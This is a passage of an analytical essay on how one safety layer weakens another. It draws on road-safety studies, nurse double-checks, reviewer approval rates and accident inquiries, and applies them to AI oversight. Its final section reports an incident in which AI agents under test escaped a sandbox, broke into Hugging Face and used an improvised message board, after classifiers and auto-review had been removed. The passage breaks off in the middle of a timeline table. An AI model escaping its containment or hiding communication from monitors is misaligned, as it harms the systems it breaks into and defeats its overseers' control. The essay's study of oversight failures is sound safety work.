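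Bicycle helmets are the best-known case in which researchers have looked for compensation and found little. Vertlib and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies and found fewer injuries among cyclists who wore helmets and only limited evidence of any harmful effect. Of the individual studies they cite, one found that helmets made no difference to speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people either a helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly just to hold an eye tracker. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although there was nothing for it to protect them from. If this result is right, feeling protected can make people take more risks in something unrelated, but we can learn little from it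 about how many cyclists get hurt.

| Measure | What people did | What happened to harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| American car standards, Peltzman's estimate | Drove more intensely (inferred) | No fall in the death rate | Full, but disputed |
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Drove faster and cornered harder | No fewer accidents | Apparently full |
| American car standards, Crandall and Graham's estimate | Some riskier driving (inferred) | Fewer deaths overall | Partial |
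| Safer NASCAR cars | Raced more recklessly | Some of the safety gain remained | Partial |
| Seat belts, Cohen and Einav's estimate | No significant sign of careless driving | Fewer deaths | None found |
| Bicycle helmets, meta-analysis | Limited evidence of any change | Fewer injuries | Little or none |

*Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) concludes that people's adaptation usually shrinks the benefit of a road-safety measure without eliminating it, a finding that fits most of these rows. It is more useful for an AI company to ask which kind of measure it has.

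### When to expect compensation

Hedlund reviewed the evidence in 2000 and proposed that people are likely to compensate for a measure if they notice it, it affects them physically or mentally, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. He meant these four conditions as rules of thumb, and they help to predict whether people will compensate but not how much.

*Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* explains that better brakes invite faster driving and a shatterproof windscreen doesn't, because drivers feel the brakes every time they slow down but don't feel the windscreen. Similarly, a code reviewer notices a classifier that puts a green tick beside each change, but may not notice a probe that runs silently on the model's internal activity. Managers are likely to know about both, because somebody will list them in the document that argues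 for a release. Hiding a layer from reviewers may therefore keep them careful without affecting the people who decide what to deploy.

A measure can affect people by making the task easier or by making them feel safer. A filter that halves a reviewer's queue makes her task easier and may also make her feel safer. A filter that screens changes after she has approved them does neither, unless she hears about it. Measures affect managers mostly by changing how safe a launch seems, so a reassuring test result could influence them more than a layer that prevents most of the failures. Several traffic researchers in Vrolix's review say that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful, because drivers get immediate feedback from the first kind. By that reasoning, an AI company should worry more about a monitor that cuts the number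 of alarms than about backups that let it restore a damaged system. The distinction isn't reliable, though, since some studies of insurance claims suggest that drivers compensate for airbags too.

The third condition, motive, differs most clearly between the groups. A taxi driver who saves five minutes can pick up another passenger. An engineer who skims a review can get back to her own code, which is usually what her manager praises. A night-shift reviewer with nothing else to do gains only some relief from boredom by skimming. Managers have customers waiting, competitors about to launch and revenue to report, so they have the strongest reason to respond to added safety with a bolder release.

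Hedlund points out that drivers have a lot of freedom because police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A company can restrict its reviewers with checklists and required tests, but managers often write the rules that bind them and can raise exposure as they like unless a board or a regulator can stop a release. The four conditions suggest that compensation at an AI company will be stronger among the managers who decide on deployment than among the staff who check individual cases. They also suggest that tight control could reduce compensation among the staff, an approach hospitals have been trying for decades.

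### Two nurses and one syringe

In medication double-checking, a second nurse verifies a drug before the first nurse gives it to a patient. Hospitals require it for dangerous drugs, and many children's hospitals require it for most drugs, since a small error in a child's dose can be serious. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original prescription and calculates the dose herself. In a primed check, the first nurse says something that may influence her, such as "It's three millilitres, isn't it?"

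In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of these, or 92.5 per cent, and an independent one on 36, or 1 per cent. For the other 231, they did an incomplete check or none. Anyone auditing signatures would have concluded that nearly everyone followed the rule. But the odds of an error were only 11 per cent lower with a double-check than without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

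The uncertainty range runs from odds of an error a third lower to a fifth higher, so the result doesn't prove that primed checks are useless. It also doesn't show that independent checks would have worked, because only 36 checks were independent. It's unclear why the second nurse added so little. She may have trusted her colleague and barely looked, or she may have looked hard and seen what her colleague had led her to expect. The first nurse may also have prepared the drug less carefully because somebody was going to check it. Trusting a colleague's work and relying on a later check are presence effects, but priming could happen even if both nurses were trying their best.

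For the remaining 1,577 doses the double-check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. When they did, the odds of an error were significantly lower, by 29 per cent, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for a check probably has a reason to doubt something, which gives her colleague a real question to answer. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful to begin with. Under either explanation, a company that made the check compulsory would be less likely to get the same benefit.

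Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cite an older study that allows a rough estimate of what a second nurse catches. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses under single-checking and 2.12 under double-checking. If the first nurse was equally careful in both, the second missed 71 per cent of the errors that reached her. That is a high miss rate for a safety layer, but the second check still removed more than a quarter of the errors. The researchers who ran the older study doubted that this reduction mattered clinically.

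Reviews of medication double-checks find little firm evidence either way. Pfeiffer (2020), commenting on a review by Koyama and colleagues, notes that only three of its 13 studies were of good quality and that one of those three showed fewer errors with double-checks. According to PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, none of the studies showed a difference in harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. That advice is reasonable, since a lack of good studies is not evidence that careful checks fail.

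Some newer data favour double-checking but are hard to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, asked whether a second nurse checked drugs as they were prepared. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. If the checks explained this difference, units with no double-checking should have done worst, but they did not differ significantly from units that double-checked every drug. Units with targeted checks may have introduced them in response to frequent errors, or may have been better at noticing errors.

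### Why the second check becomes a formality

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow the double-checking rule. They repeat the finding that adherence can exceed 90 per cent while only about 1 per cent of checks are independent, but that finding comes from Westbrook's hospital, so it doesn't add new evidence. A separate study of a British children's hospital similarly found that nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation, the step that takes the most thought, in fewer than a third of cases.

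Much of the neglect comes from working conditions rather than trust in another layer. Nurses told researchers about interruptions, crowded medicine rooms and colleagues who were too busy to help. In a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79 to 5 per cent after managers retrained the nurses and introduced a standard procedure. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to the difficulty of finding a second nurse, but a manager who saw only the figures might have blamed complacency.

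Other findings look like the laboratory effects. In one set of focus groups, nurses reported checking more when they had less confidence in their colleagues, as people with poor partners did in the experiments. Junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. A new engineer may be similarly reluctant to challenge a change that her team lead has already approved.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital to prepare morphine for a dummy patient in a room full of planted mistakes, as a training exercise. The hospital requires an independent double-check for opioids. The typical pair did one of the check's seven parts, although two assessors were watching. Only 22 per cent of the participants had rated their knowledge of the safety rules as high beforehand, so many may have skipped parts because they didn't know what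 an independent check involved, rather than because they were relying on their partner.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse work from the original order and not see the first nurse's result until she has her own. This makes sense, but they also report that none of the studies in Koyama's review compared error rates for independent and primed checks, so the argument for independence relies more on reasoning than on ward data.

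### What nurses believe about it

Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 nurses in the cancer departments of three Swiss hospitals, 70 per cent of those they asked. Among the respondents, 86 per cent agreed that double-checking can catch one person's errors, and 92 per cent thought the extra safety justified the resources. But 28 per cent agreed that it is often a superficial routine in everyday practice, and 45 per cent agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake.

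Fifteen per cent of the nurses said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30 per cent said that some of their colleagues did. Both answers can be true, because several nurses may have had the same careless colleague in mind. But people are also poor judges of their own attention, and 95 per cent of these nurses believed they noticed when theirs had lapsed.

A survey like this can show which explanations are plausible, but it can't give a miss rate. Nearly all the nurses found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs they had prepared, and half agreed that a double-check shares the responsibility. Both attitudes could lead them to take less care. But two-thirds said they were especially vigilant when a drug required a double-check, because the requirement meant the drug was dangerous. An extra check can therefore also serve as a warning. An AI company that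 sends only its riskiest changes to a second reviewer might get some of this benefit, but would probably lose it by sending every change.

Staff beliefs about safety checks can also adapt to the procedure in place. Schwappach and colleagues describe a hospital that abolished double-checking against its nurses' wishes. A year and a half later, the nurses welcomed the change and said that checking alone made them feel more accountable.

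### Reviewers and approval buttons

Software companies use a similar arrangement when they ask an engineer to approve a colleague's change. Porter, Siy, Toman and Votta (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development*, randomly assigned one, two or four experienced developers to inspect each piece of a commercial product. The number of reviewers did not significantly affect how effectively they found defects. Developers in larger teams may have tried less hard, or they may have found the same defects. A randomised trial at Meta has since tested whether making one reviewer responsible helps.

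Neither kind of trial shows what happens when an automatic reviewer goes first. A company could find out from its own records by comparing how long engineers spend reviewing similar changes, and how many faults they let through, before and after it introduces the tool. Measuring time alone would not be enough, because the circuit-board students looked for just as long and still missed more, and an engineer can spend less time without being careless if the tool has already fixed the spelling mistakes.

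Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these requests, and worried that people who approve so many stop reading them. The approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests, though Anthropic may well be right.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and two users each refuse 70. The first reads every request and refuses 18 dangerous ones and 52 harmless ones that she considers a waste of time. The second refuses 70 at random, which stops one or two of the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 93 per cent, but the first approves a tenth of the dangerous requests and the second more than nine-tenths. If an agent asked only for things that its user wanted, the right approval rate would be 100 per cent.

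Users who stop approving each step may still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users in more than two-fifths. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. Whether that is safer depends on how quickly an action can do damage, because a user can interrupt an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file but can't step in before one that deletes a database in an instant.

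To measure carelessness, a company would have to know which requests should have been refused. It could mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests in with the agent's own, or have experts judge a random sample afterwards. To measure the presence effect, it would also need results from users with no classifier behind them.

### Outcomes, procedures and beliefs

Road researchers mostly count crashes and deaths, the outcomes people care about. They need a large number of cases, and even then an expected benefit may fail to appear for reasons other than behaviour, as with the cars that others hit from behind. An AI company hopes to have almost no serious accidents, so it will rarely be able to estimate a behavioural offset this way. It can count near misses, but the count will depend on how hard people look for them.

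Hospital researchers often record whether staff followed the procedure, which produces plenty of data quickly, but the results depend as much on the rules as on the staff. Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, checked 2,008 drips at 16 English hospital trusts and found at least one breach of local rules in 48 per cent of them, with rates from 10 per cent at one trust to 100 per cent at another. Trusts with elaborate labelling rules tended to have high rates, while half the trusts had no general rule on labelling the tubes, so an unlabelled tube there usually didn't count as a breach. Similarly, an AI company may have a perfect compliance record only because its rules are undemanding.

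Approval logs also record procedure, showing that someone clicked a button but not what she understood. Surveys record what people are willing to say about themselves and their colleagues. Westbrook's study is more informative than most because observers recorded how each check was done and a separate reviewer looked for errors in the same doses. Both records were needed to reach the main finding, that a rule nearly everyone obeyed made no detectable difference to the number of mistakes.

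## Accident investigations in layered systems

After a serious accident, investigators can recover recordings, read memos and question people under oath. This often lets them establish what each person checked and whom they were relying on, which approval logs seldom show. The people involved are also trained professionals with lives at stake, unlike students in a laboratory. But investigators can't rerun the events without one of the layers to see whether people would have taken more care. The most useful evidence is usually what people wrote before the accident, because they had no failure to explain at the time.

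### Challenger's second seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. Before every flight, a series of readiness reviews ran from Thiokol through Marshall up to NASA headquarters, and each was a chance to stop the launch.

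The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the history of the booster joint. A test in 1977 showed that the pressure of ignition bent the joint open instead of closing it, which could keep the secondary O-ring from sealing. Engineers at Marshall asked for a redesign, but NASA classed the joint as "1R", the category for redundant components that endanger the shuttle only if both fail. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall changed the classification to "1", which officially made the joint a single point of failure that needed a waiver to fly. Headquarters signed the waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

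People continued to count the second seal as a backup. Glynn Lunney, a shuttle manager involved in approving the waiver, testified that he had assumed there would be two working seals most of the time. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying with a single seal included a test result suggesting that the second seal would stay in place. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still labelled the joint 1R long after the change.

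The backup seal mattered more once primary seals began to burn, which the designers had never expected. After damage on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol assured Marshall that the secondary ring was an adequate backup. It also calculated that gas could erode a primary ring by at most 0.090 inches, and found that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. In January 1985, on a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C), soot got past primary seals. Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the damage had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review. The chart called the risk acceptable "because of limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped treating the seals as redundant more than two years earlier.

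The reviewers had raised their alarm threshold because they trusted another layer, and they recorded that reason a year before the accident. They also overestimated that layer. In August 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, would be less likely to seal over the next 160, and would have only a slight chance after that. Cold made sealing even less likely. In Thiokol's tests, an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with metal that moved away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Cold also slowed the primary ring, so the secondary was least dependable in the conditions most likely to make the primary fail. The accident therefore involved failure dependence between the rings as well as the presence effect among the reviewers.

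The backup ring saved at least one joint. In April 1985 a primary ring in a booster's nozzle never sealed, and gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The backup ring also eroded, but it held. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded with a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six consecutive flights. According to a problem report quoted by the Rogers Commission, one reason for not delaying the first of these flights was that a leak check had confirmed the backup ring was seated.

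The leak check was doing harm. Thiokol and NASA had raised its air pressure to make sure the seals worked, although they knew that the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with trouble in the nozzle seals rose from 12 to 56 per cent after the first increase, and to 88 per cent after the second. Nobody had become careless, so the case shows that a check can weaken another layer physically as well as by changing how people behave.

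On the evening before Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall told the Rogers Commission that he had pointed out that the secondary ring was in position to seal if gas got past the primary. Mulloy argued that the primary would hold by itself, so faith in the backup was only one reason for going ahead. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Robert Lund, the vice president who had presented the engineers' advice, said they had found themselves trying to prove the motor would fail, when they normally had to prove it was ready.

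More senior managers never got to judge the dispute over the seals for themselves. Later that night Mulloy discussed the weather at sea with Arnold Aldrich, a more senior shuttle manager, but did not mention the argument about the seals. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that there had been a concern but everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

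The Commission found that Thiokol and Marshall had continued to rely on the secondary O-ring long after NASA declared that it was not a true backup. It also found that they had accepted growing risk because they "got away with it last time", a pattern that Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. That pattern can occur without a backup, but the two problems probably reinforced each other, since a backup that sometimes works lets people escape the consequences of a risk more often.

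### Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Several layers should have prevented this: a schedule of friendly flights, electronic identification, a visual check by each pilot, and a radar plane with a crew of 19 who tracked aircraft and could warn the fighters. The schedule in the fighters' cockpits did not list the helicopters, and the electronic check gave no reliable sign that they were friendly. The remaining safeguards were the pilots' visual checks and the radar plane's crew.

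The lead pilot flew past, decided he had seen Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm it. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation. The wingman later said he had not positively identified them, but he raised no objection before they fired. Each pilot treated the other's judgement as support for the attack, so the two visual checks amounted to one.

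Both pilots also had reason to expect a warning from the radar plane. They had reported the contacts to its crew twice, and a controller had answered without mentioning any friendly helicopters. Another controller on the plane had been in touch with the Black Hawks earlier but had not handed them over to the controller guiding the fighters. Neither the two controllers nor the officers supervising them gave a warning.

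The US Air Force's accident board found that the crew had no clear understanding of who was responsible for the helicopters. A 1997 review by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, criticised the board for repeating a senior officer's mistaken claim that he had no authority to stop the attack. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), attributed the crew's silence partly to diffusion of responsibility. That is plausible, but a crew member who never connected the helicopters with the fighters' targets would not have known there was a job to leave to a colleague. The evidence for unclear duties is much better than the evidence about what each person on the plane was thinking.

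### Warheads from Minot

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota meant to send 12 cruise missiles without warheads to Barksdale in Louisiana, but six of the missiles had nuclear warheads. The crews who took the missiles out of storage, towed them, loaded them and flew them should all have checked for warheads. A member of the bomber's crew looked at some missiles, but only under the wing where none had warheads. The warheads went without their special guard for about 36 hours, until airmen unloading the bomber at Barksdale noticed them.

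Suppose that each of the four crews independently skipped its check one time in 100. All four would skip the same missile once in 100 million moves. If each skipped the check one time in three, all four would do so once in 81 moves. It is therefore much more likely that skipping had become common at Minot, or that something linked the crews' lapses, than that four reliable checks all happened to fail on one day. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the lessons of past disasters to AI and warn that organisations calculate a tiny risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts, and then ignore it.

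The link between the lapses is less clear. Each crew may well have trusted the one before it, since a missile that had left storage would seem to have been checked. But the Air Force's investigation blamed a general erosion of weapons-handling standards, and a Defense Science Board task force described a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission since the Cold War. If the crews had all stopped taking the procedure seriously, each would have skipped it even as the only check.

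### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, holds most of the American stock of highly enriched uranium. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut their way in and reached the building where it is stored. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) described "multiple system failures on several levels", including inept responses to alarms, neglected equipment and too much reliance on compensatory measures. (DOE is the Department of Energy. Compensatory measures are temporary substitutes, such as extra patrols while a camera is out of order.)

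The alarms worked, but according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, guards ignored them because false alarms were routine and the cameras covering the area were broken. Oak Ridge Today reported that one important camera had been out for about six months, and that guards who heard the activists hammering on the wall of the building mistook them for maintenance workers. A single guard arrived about 20 minutes later.

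With a working camera, a guard can check an alarm by glancing at a screen. Without one, somebody has to drive out and look, so each false alarm takes more time and the best alarm threshold rises. At Y-12, then, one layer weakened the next by failing, which is not a presence effect.

Compensatory measures work more like a presence effect, because once extra patrols cover for a broken camera, repairing it seems less urgent and the temporary arrangement can last for months. In *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, POGO goes further and asks who knew that there were no extra patrols where these cameras were out. If that is right, people were relying on patrols that did not exist.

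Responsibility was also divided among two contractors and a federal agency. B&W Y-12 ran the site, WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards, and the National Nuclear Security Administration oversaw the work. POGO's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* quotes the Inspector General's finding that both the contractors' governance and the government's oversight had missed early signs of the breakdown. Each organisation may have expected another to act, but the finding would be equally true if all three had known about the cameras and decided that repairs could wait.

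Budget pressure is a strong rival explanation. Security Magazine reported that the agency had told the site's managers to plan for smaller security budgets, and that WSI-Oak Ridge had cut patrols and announced 70 security job cuts, a plan it dropped after the break-in. *IG report finds ‘multiple system failures’ at Y-12, inept alarm responses* (Huotari, 2012) lists weak management of contracts and resources among the Inspector General's other findings.

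In a later inquiry, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector had found a written test, meant to check whether the guards had improved, in the patrol vehicle of an official from the guard contractor. A sample of guards was due to take the test the next day, and federal officials had to rewrite it. A high score on the original might have shown only that the guards had seen the questions.

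### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. AI developers write similar documents to justify releasing a model. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before, that was supposed to identify such dangers.

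Three organisations shared the work. BAE Systems, which made and supported the aircraft, identified and assessed the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the contract and had to deal with any hazards that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. A serious effort by any of the three might have exposed the problem.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, found that BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer, the project team. The team gave its part of the work to someone too junior, supervised him poorly and accepted BAE's work without reading it carefully. The representative of QinetiQ, the adviser, supported signing the work off without having read BAE's reports. The project team could point to BAE's expertise and QinetiQ's approval,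 and QinetiQ could assume that the other two knew their own aircraft.

Haddon-Cave found that all three also believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as paperwork even if they are solely responsible for it. He blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence as well. Making one person answerable for the safety case would have addressed the divided responsibility, but that person would still have needed a reason to suspect there were hazards to find.

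The independent adviser's role is the most worrying part of the case for anyone who relies on outside assessment. QinetiQ added almost no scrutiny, but its name on the document made it look as though a separate layer had examined the aircraft, and its approval made it easier for the project team to stop looking.

### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driving software was supposed to avoid her, and the operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over if it failed. The car also had collision warning and automatic braking from its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber had fitted a camera facing the operator so that supervisors could check her behaviour, and until the previous autumn a second employee would have been in the passenger seat.

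The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined these layers one at a time in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. After that second, the software would not brake hard if braking could only make the crash less severe.

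The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

Uber's engineers let the software do less in an emergency because a person was watching, and the operator watched less, apparently because the software usually drove well. Each layer's weakness was tolerable only if the other layer was strong. The engineers' reliance on the operator is unusually well documented because it was part of the design, but the operator's reliance on the software is an inference. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which gave operators plenty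 of reason to relax. But people also look at their phones in cars that can't drive themselves, so her distraction may not have come from trusting the software.

Uber had switched off Volvo's safety functions during automated driving because their radar might have interfered with its own. The NTSB does not claim that Uber did this because an operator was present. When Uber resumed testing after the crash, it solved the problem by changing its radar's frequency and left Volvo's braking on. Volvo's simulations suggested that a standard car of the same model might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

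Uber switched from two operators per car to one less than six months before the crash. The second operator's main job had been to log unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made logging simpler, and Uber told investigators that using one operator per car allowed it to put more test cars on the road. With the same staff, it could run up to twice as many, so exposure to crash risk could rise while fewer people watched each car. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, still used two operators per car.

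The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of safety and given the remaining operator more to do. The first part is less certain, because Skitka's two-person crews missed as many events in the laboratory as people who flew alone, and Uber's second operator was often looking at a laptop. But a second operator would surely have noticed the driver watching a television show, so the second operator may have mattered more for watching the driver than for watching the road.

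Supervisors could also have noticed inattentive operators, but they seldom watched the camera recordings, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, and dismissed half of them. Uber therefore knew that some operators were not watching the road when the company was moving to a system that relied on one person to watch it. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash.

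The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

### How directly the reports support each mechanism

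| Case | What people did | Mechanism | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Accepted damage to the primary seal | Higher alarm threshold because of a backup | Direct: managers gave this reason in writing a year earlier |
| Black Hawks | Gave no warning and did not question the identification | Diffusion of responsibility | Direct for unclear duties, inferred for motives |
| Minot | Skipped successive checks for warheads | Reliance on earlier checks | Indirect: investigators blamed declining standards |
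| Y-12 | Dismissed alarms and left cameras broken | Higher alarm threshold; reliance on substitutes | Direct for reliance on substitutes, weak for diffusion among contractors |
| Nimrod | Approved a safety case without proper scrutiny | Diffusion of responsibility | Direct for the lack of scrutiny, mixed with a shared belief that the aircraft was safe |
| Tempe, operator | Watched a phone instead of the road | Automation complacency | Direct for the distraction, inferred for its cause |
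| Tempe, Uber | Limited emergency braking; ran more cars with one operator each | Reliance on the operator; greater exposure | Direct for braking, partial for staffing |

Only the Challenger and Uber braking cases come close to proving a presence effect. In both, records show that people accepted less protection from one layer because they were counting on another. In the other cases, investigators found that several layers were weak at once, which could have resulted from reliance or from a common cause.

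### What accident reports can't show

Investigators know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer and decisions look worse. Vaughan set out to study Challenger as a possible case of misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of picking the three most controversial apparent rule violations to study closely and discovering that all of them had complied with NASA's rules. Waivers, for example, were part of a formal procedure. A reader who sees six waivers in a row before a disaster will think the people who signed them were reckless, but those people may have thought they were being careful.

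Some of the criticism isn't hindsight, because NASA had the data before the launch to see that seal damage was more common on colder flights. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights with seal damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. When the Rogers Commission included those, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been only about 1 in 300.

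Records made before or during an accident deserve more trust than recollections. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such use, and her phone records showed that a television show had been streaming. Few of the other cases have comparable records. Testimony about what someone assumed a colleague was doing is especially easy to reshape afterwards, because having relied on a colleague is also a defence.

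Selection bias makes it hard to tell from accident reports whether one safety layer weakened another. Every report on an accident in a layered system will describe several weak layers, whether or not they affected each other. Suppose that engineers skim half of all code changes because a classifier has already screened them. They miss three in ten of the dangerous changes they skim and one in ten of those they read properly. Skimming will turn up in three-quarters of the accidents. If skimming made no difference, it would still turn up in half of them, and an investigator who looked only at accidents would probably blame it each time. To tell whether skimming matters, she also needs to know how often engineers skim when nothing goes wrong.

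Kroll and colleagues observe that before famous disasters, people usually knew about the hazards and failed to act. This observation calls for caution, because engineers also know about hazards in systems that never fail. The arithmetic on the Minot missiles has a similar weakness. Thousands of organisations rely on several checks in a row, and we hear about the one where every check failed. An extraordinary coincidence at one of them is therefore less surprising, though one with odds of 1 in 100 million would probably still be surprising.

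The reports contain a few cases in which a later layer worked. The airmen at Barksdale found the warheads, the secondary ring held in April 1985, and supervisors at Uber caught 18 operators with phones. But these successes are on record mostly because somebody later investigated a failure. Nobody wrote a report about the wingmen who corrected their leaders, or the guards who still went to check an alarm after many false ones.

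All six cases also have rival explanations: launch schedules for Challenger, confused procedures over Iraq, a neglected mission at Minot, budget cuts at Y-12 and the Ministry of Defence, and Uber's wish to test more cars. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents arise from many contributing factors and often have no single root cause, so choosing one explanation may be a mistake. Pressure and reliance on other layers can easily work together. A manager who needs to save money has a motive to cut a safety check, and the remaining checks let her believe that the cut is safe. Removing either the motive or the belief might be enough to prevent the cut.

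To tell whether people slacken because they have another layer to rely on, an investigator would have to compare people under the same pressure with and without one. Uber may once have had the footage to do this, because its cameras were recording operators before and after the company moved from two people per car to one. Operators should have watched the road more once they were alone if having a partner encourages people to slacken, and less if a partner mainly keeps them attentive. The NTSB's report doesn't include this comparison, which would have required someone to watch a sample of trips on which nothing happened.

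## Incident reports and policies of AI developers

Uber had cameras on its operators but seldom watched the recordings. AI developers keep much fuller records of their agents, often including every command an agent ran, the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the time of each alert. Their incident reports therefore describe the agents in great detail, but give much less detail about why staff made their decisions. Each company also chooses what to publish about its own mistakes.

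### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can turn security flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet, and a security tool monitored the network for suspicious activity. But OpenAI had left out several layers that protect its public products: classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

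OpenAI's stated reason for leaving out these layers was to get an accurate measurement, not that it trusted the sandbox. If a classifier blocks an attack, testers can't tell whether the model could have carried it out, and they need to know that to decide which safeguards the model requires. But removing the layers was safe only if the sandbox worked, and over about eight weeks OpenAI's staff saw several signs that it didn't.

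| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
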